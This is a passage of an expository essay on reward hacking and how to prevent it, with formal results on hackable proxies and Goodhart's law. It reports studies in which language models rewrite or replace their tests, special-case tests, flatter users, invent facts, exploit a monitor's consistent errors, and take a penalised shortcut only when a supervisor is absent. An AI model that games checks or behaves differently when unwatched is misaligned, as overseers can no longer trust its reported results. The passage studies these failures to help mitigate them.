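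A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with artificial ones that made errors at random. The artificial monitors prevented exploits as well or better, even when they were less accurate. A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, so training can favour answers that exploit them, while random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Ofria's digital organisms had got past a filter with a consistent weakness in much the same way.

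A penalty also has to make exploits worth less than honest attempts. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and it lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. The monitor was 90 percent accurate, so an exploit earned 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt with a 35 percent chance of success earned 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, where 0.3 is the average penalty from wrongly flagging a tenth of honest programs. If the model could solve only 10 percent of the problems, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 points on average, less than the exploit.

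This suggests that easier problems should reduce exploits, and Wong and colleagues found that they did. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, got more mixed results with two other small models that could rewrite their tests. At first, both models wrote replacement tests that their own programs failed. They then tried honest solutions, but received little reward and returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other, which solved fewer, still returned to the exploit. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could influence training, both models returned to rewriting the tests sooner.

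Wu and Tang also lowered the reward for answers when the model's internal activity resembled its activity for text about taking shortcuts. They report that this suppressed exploits more robustly than altering the activity while the model wrote its answers. But they concede that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler, and they gave the models access only to study the behaviour.

More careful monitoring can still help when a developer can't close a loophole. Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the medical task and to a biography-writing task in which the model could score well by inventing facts. Neither task has a test file to lock, and a false statement in a biography uses the same actions as a true one. In some versions, exploit rates fell to their level before training.

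### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

The last row of the table above describes inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the exploit during training and remove the request afterwards. The aim is to teach the model to exploit the task only when asked. In some runs with Qwen3-4B, the model rarely used the exploit once the request was gone, while in others it used the exploit almost all the time.

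*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) presents a related method that also leaves the reward unchanged. The model first answers a prompt that discourages exploits. The developers then train it as if it had given that answer to a prompt that permits exploits.

Suppose the first prompt tells the model not to special-case the tests, but an answer special-cases them anyway and earns a high reward. Ordinary training would reinforce special-casing despite the instruction. With the prompts switched, training reinforces it only as a response to a prompt that permits it. Most answers should be honest because the model wrote them under the stricter prompt, so training also teaches it to answer honestly when exploits are allowed. Inoculation prompting lacks this second effect because the model writes its answers under a prompt that asks for exploits.

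In the experiments, recontextualization kept models from learning to special-case wrong tests, replace test functions, flatter users, or satisfy a scoring rule at the expense of good answers. The model can still produce every exploit and the reward still favours them, so the method neither restricts the design space nor corrects the objective. It could be especially useful for flattery, which is hard to forbid or measure. Where the model can replace tests, the method leaves that loophole open, so later ordinary training could still teach the exploit.

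### Standard training fixes in text gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tried several common adjustments to reinforcement learning that leave the reward unchanged. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tasks from 2017, into text for language models. Some of these tasks have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants. In a simplified boat race, for example, agents earn observed reward by crossing arrows on a track, and the hidden reward measures progress around the track.

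The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the boat race, the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, much like the boat in the CoastRunners lagoon. The two largest models earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward of nearly zero. A larger model without this training completed laps and earned a hidden reward of 48.

Across the tasks, the researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, asking the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves and rewarding randomness. None of these stopped the exploits. A small bonus for randomness had almost no effect on them, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

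Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures mainly to too little exploration, because the models settled on an exploit before they found the intended behaviour. But the reward explains much of the boat race result. The larger model's observed reward for completing laps was about 24, so a model that discovered laps would have gained only two points by switching. If reversing over an arrow had taken back its points, the exploit would have earned nothing.

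In another task, a short route crosses a square where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward deducts those points every time. Asking the model to explore delayed the exploit, but once the model found the short route, it took it, because that route scored higher whenever the supervisor was away. Correcting the reward would require a way to detect the crossing without the supervisor. A wall in front of the square would stop the agent whether or not the supervisor was present.

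## What can be proved about limits and imperfect objectives

In the cases so far, designers mostly judged a repair by running the optimizer again. A clean run shows only that the optimizer did not find an exploit that time, while a proof could also cover behaviours that no run has produced. Researchers have therefore asked when an agent can safely maximize a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true one. The answer depends on both the proxy and the policies available to the agent.

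### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

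J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A true reward and a proxy are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no pair, π and π′, for which the true reward ranks π′ higher and the proxy ranks π higher. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal. Two rewards are therefore unhackable if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The question is whether any other pairs of rewards are unhackable.

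Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks cleaning fewer rooms above cleaning more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, rewarding each equally is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 in total, above cleaning the last one alone.

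The robot in this example always makes the same choice. Letting it also choose at random enlarges the design space without changing either reward, and makes the attic-and-bedroom proxy hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 points under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 1 point under the true reward but 0 under the proxy. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though it does less work.

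### Why full freedom always allows a reversal

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial. This result assumes that the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

The proof uses a policy's visit counts, F(s, a), which record how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if later rewards do. The expected reward is

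J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for each visit. It is therefore linear in the visit counts, so doubling a count doubles what it contributes.

With only two counts, x and y, each policy is a point in the plane, and each reward is a linear function that increases fastest in one direction. If that direction differs between two rewards, some step raises one reward and lowers the other. Suppose the proxy is x and the true reward is x + y. A step that raises x by 1 and lowers y by 2 raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can always take a small version of this step.

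The theorem applies even if the agent has this freedom only in a small region of the policy space. It therefore still holds if the agent uses only policies that score within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

A finite set of policies is different because there are gaps between the policies' visit counts. If a designer starts with the true reward and slowly turns its uphill direction, the ranking stays the same until two policies tie. The reward then no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it ranks no pair backwards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the original theorem also needs to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, the first tie makes the reward trivial.

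Most design limits do not leave a finite set of policies. If a designer bans one action and at least two remain, the agent can still mix the remaining actions in any proportion, and the theorem applies to the smaller task. But a ban can remove the behaviours that the two rewards rank differently, so that both rewards rank all the remaining policies identically.

### A tidying robot with five policies

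Suppose a robot tidies a house for an hour. Its designer values each item put in the right place at 1 point, each item hidden in the wrong cabinet at −1 and each item thrown away at −2. The original proxy gives 1 point for every item that disappears from view, whatever happened to it. The repaired proxy keeps this rule but subtracts 2 points for each item in the wrong cabinet.

| Policy | Right place | Wrong cabinet | Thrown away | True reward | Original proxy | Repaired proxy |
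|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 12 | 0 | −12 | 12 | −12 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 15 | −30 | 15 | 15 |

If the robot can use only policies A, B and C, the original proxy is safe because it ranks them in the right order, and an optimizer chooses C. Adding D makes the proxy unsafe, because D has the highest proxy score but a true reward of −12.

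The repaired proxy matches the true reward on policies A to D. But if the robot can also use E, the optimizer makes it throw away 15 items. Policies A to D never throw anything away, so the proxy would have matched the true reward on them no matter how many points it gave for throwing an item away.

A more cautious repair would count only items in the right place. It does not reverse the order of any two of these five policies. But a sixth policy that puts nine items in the right place and hides five would score 9, above C's 8, although its true reward is only 4.

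Locking the bin would make the repaired proxy equal to the true reward for every remaining policy, including random ones. The repair corrects the proxy's reward for hiding things, and the lock prevents the behaviour that the repair does not cover.

Limits can bound the damage from a reversal even when they cannot prevent every reversal. If the designer keeps the original proxy but locks the bin and stops the robot from hiding more than two items per hour, the proxy overstates the true reward by at most 4 points. The pair is still hackable, but switching to a policy with a higher proxy score always lowers the true reward by less than 4 points, if at all, whereas D is 19 points worse than C. Banning all hiding would make the proxy exact but would exclude B and C, which each hide one item.

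### A guarantee for two policies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee for their method of repairing a reward using comparisons. If a further repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable relative to two policies, the trained policy and the reference policy.

This formalizes the promise that the trained policy will do at least as well as the reference policy. If A is the reference for the tidying robot, a trained policy worth 2 points satisfies the guarantee, although C is worth 7. The guarantee covers only one pair of policies, while even a tiny task with ten states and four actions has about a million deterministic policies, which form about 550 billion pairs.

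The proof requires the method to compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and the repaired reward to agree with every judgment. It also assumes that the judge makes no errors and ranks runs by how far their decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether people would rank whole runs this way.

The pair is well chosen, however, because it includes the policy the optimizer found. If training led the tidying robot to E, comparing E with A would expose it. But longer training can produce a new policy the guarantee doesn't cover, which may be what happened when the insulin policy got worse.

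### Reversals caused by a simulator

A simulator can also reverse the order of two policies even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, an imperfect simulator ranks some pair backwards, unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or all policies have the same value in either the simulator or reality.

Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies helps less with simulators than with rewards. For some tasks and finite sets, every simulator that changes the ranking of the policies without making them all equal also reverses the order of at least two of them. An early error changes which states come later, so a policy's value is not linear in the simulator's probabilities, and the argument about slowly turning a slope fails.

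Planning less far ahead does give a guarantee. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most δ. The simulator and reality then never disagree about a pair by more than ε points each, provided that the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to it, is below

√(ε / δ)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows a horizon of 10 steps. With a simulator a hundred times as accurate, it allows 100. Shortening the horizon changes the objective because the agent gives less weight to later rewards. A robot that plans only 10 steps ahead may not learn to walk. The formula is conservative, so a longer horizon may be safe in practice.

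### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think that unhackability is too strict a requirement for a proxy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. Their definition of a proxy therefore requires only that it and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

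The agent that blocks the on-ramp fits this definition. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic says little about what happens if they do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let the agent optimize the proxy but subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They measure the distance as

χ² = Σ (new share − reference share)² / reference share

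where each share is the fraction of time that a policy spends in a particular state taking a particular action, again with less weight on later steps. Suppose human drivers spend 0.1 percent of the time stopped on the ramp, and the new policy spends 20 percent. This alone makes χ² about 40. KL divergence, the measure that chatbot developers commonly use, would be only about 0.9. If the reference policy never visits a state, χ² becomes infinite when the new policy does. The penalty is therefore a soft limit on unusual behaviour and a hard limit on behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

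The main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and χ² = 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. If the agent moves further from the reference policy, to χ² = 1, but raises the proxy gain only to 0.5, the bound falls to −0.125. The true reward may still have improved, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

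A weak correlation makes the guarantee hard to use. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. This threshold is 60 percent of the maximum for a correlation of 0.8 and 95 percent for a correlation of 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some tasks the bound is never positive, even though a policy exists that is better under both rewards.

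### States visited and actions chosen

Developers often keep a new policy close to a reference policy by comparing the probabilities the two assign to actions in each state. This comparison can miss small differences that add up. In the insulin task, an agent trained on the proxy learns to give slightly less insulin per dose than the reference policy, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

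Suppose a robot walks beside a pit it cannot escape. Raising the chance of a fall from 0.1 to 2 percent per step barely changes its choice of actions, but it raises the chance that the robot is in the pit after 100 steps from about 10 to 87 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no measure based only on actions can guarantee a minimum true reward. A chatbot that gives a single answer is an exception, because its answer doesn't affect any later state.

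They tested both kinds of closeness in five tasks, four of which are similar to ones Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used. In the chatbot task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, using χ² and the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Close in actions | Close in states and actions | Trained on true reward |
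|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tried |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. Staying close in states and actions improved on the reference in all four tasks where this differed from staying close in actions alone. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 percent, and the best variant, which compared only states, achieved 21 percent. Good pandemic rules may be too different from the reference policy's for an agent that stays close to that policy to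 find them.

The results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best coefficient by looking at the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended coefficient, but its formula includes r, which a designer can only estimate by finding out the true reward for some of the reference policy's behaviour. That is still easier than specifying the true reward for every possible behaviour.

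Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that staying near a reference often prevents real improvement. Their method filters the agent's experience instead. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the method simulates further training with and without that experience, then scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimates. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven small tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

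If the estimates are always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience never makes the simulated policy worse by more than 2ε. But this bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could accumulate, and nothing guarantees that ε is small. The method also needs some initial data without exploits, so it replaces the reference policy with a different source of trusted behaviour.

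### Which failures a limit can prevent

These theorems do not distinguish between the reasons a proxy fails. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** A search that selects for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. A limit helps if it leaves candidates with smaller errors, as the swarm modules may have done. Halving the standard deviation of the errors raises that candidate's expected true value to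 3.2. A limit that removes candidates without regard to their errors mostly leaves fewer candidates to choose from.

The size of the largest errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the shape of the error distribution determines whether heavy optimization is useless or harmful. Harm is more likely when very large errors are fairly common. When they are, a limit can be valuable even if it excludes only extreme cases, as the two-item limit did for the tidying robot.

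**Extremal.** Optimization can also push a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy to work. Suppose the proxy is x, the true value is x − x²/100, and the designer has seen only values of x up to 10. In this range, the proxy overstates the true value by at most 1. At x = 200, the proxy is 200 but the true value is −200. Limiting x to at most 10 prevents this and allows a true value of 9, but it rules out the best choice, x = 50, which has a true value of 25.

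Limits are most useful here because the designer only needs to know where the proxy has worked so far, not how it fails. Ha's bounds on leg size and the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues both use this idea. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Setting a limit in advance is therefore safer than waiting for early signs of failure.

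In the **causal** case, an action can raise the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes a grade without teaching the student anything. A limit works if the manipulation requires a separate action, such as editing the gradebook, but less well if it uses the same actions as honest work, as special-casing does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be longer. Optimizing against it produces longer answers that are no better. A word limit would cap the padding, but only a better objective would remove the agent's incentive to fill the available space.

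In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals can deliberately exploit the measure. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A ban on breeding would have worked only if officials could enforce it, whereas ending the payments would have removed the reason to breed. Limits are least dependable in this case because an agent that wants the reward can look for a method the rules don't cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its results may not hold once models are capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy.

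Many real exploits involve more than one of these mechanisms. Blocking the on-ramp is extremal because it takes traffic outside its normal range, and causal because it raises the average speed without shortening commutes. Staying close to human driving prevents the exploit by keeping traffic within that range, and measuring commuting time prevents it because blocking the ramp no longer improves the score.

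### Finding a safe design space

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize a reward must prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization. Their theorems support this advice but don't identify which policies to exclude. The proof for finite policy sets constructs a proxy by changing the true reward until two policies tie, but a designer who knew the true reward could use it directly.

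Checking a proposed limit has the same problem. To confirm that three policies for the tidying robot were safe, the designer needed to know the true value of each. In a large design space, the designer would have to judge behaviours that nobody has seen. Laidlaw and colleagues object similarly to constrained reinforcement learning, which they think only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints.

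That objection is too strong if it means that the two tasks are always equally hard. A limit can be easier to specify because it needs only a boundary. To lock the robot's bin, the designer has to think of the bin and know that throwing things away is bad, but does not have to know how bad it is compared with hiding them.

The definition of hackability can also make a proxy look more dangerous than it is. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a dishwashing robot that happened to solve climate change would count as a reversal, because its reward for washing dishes might be low. They suggest weakening the standard by either ignoring reversals below a certain size or counting how many pairs a proxy gets wrong.

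A designer could estimate that number by sampling. If people compare 300 randomly chosen pairs of policies and find no reversals, they can be about 95 percent confident that the proxy reverses fewer than 1 percent of pairs. But an optimizer searches for the highest proxy score instead of choosing policies at random, and the policy with that score may be in one of the reversed pairs. Comparing the policies that training produces, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, is a better use of the same number of judgments, but the comparisons have to continue for as long as the optimization does.
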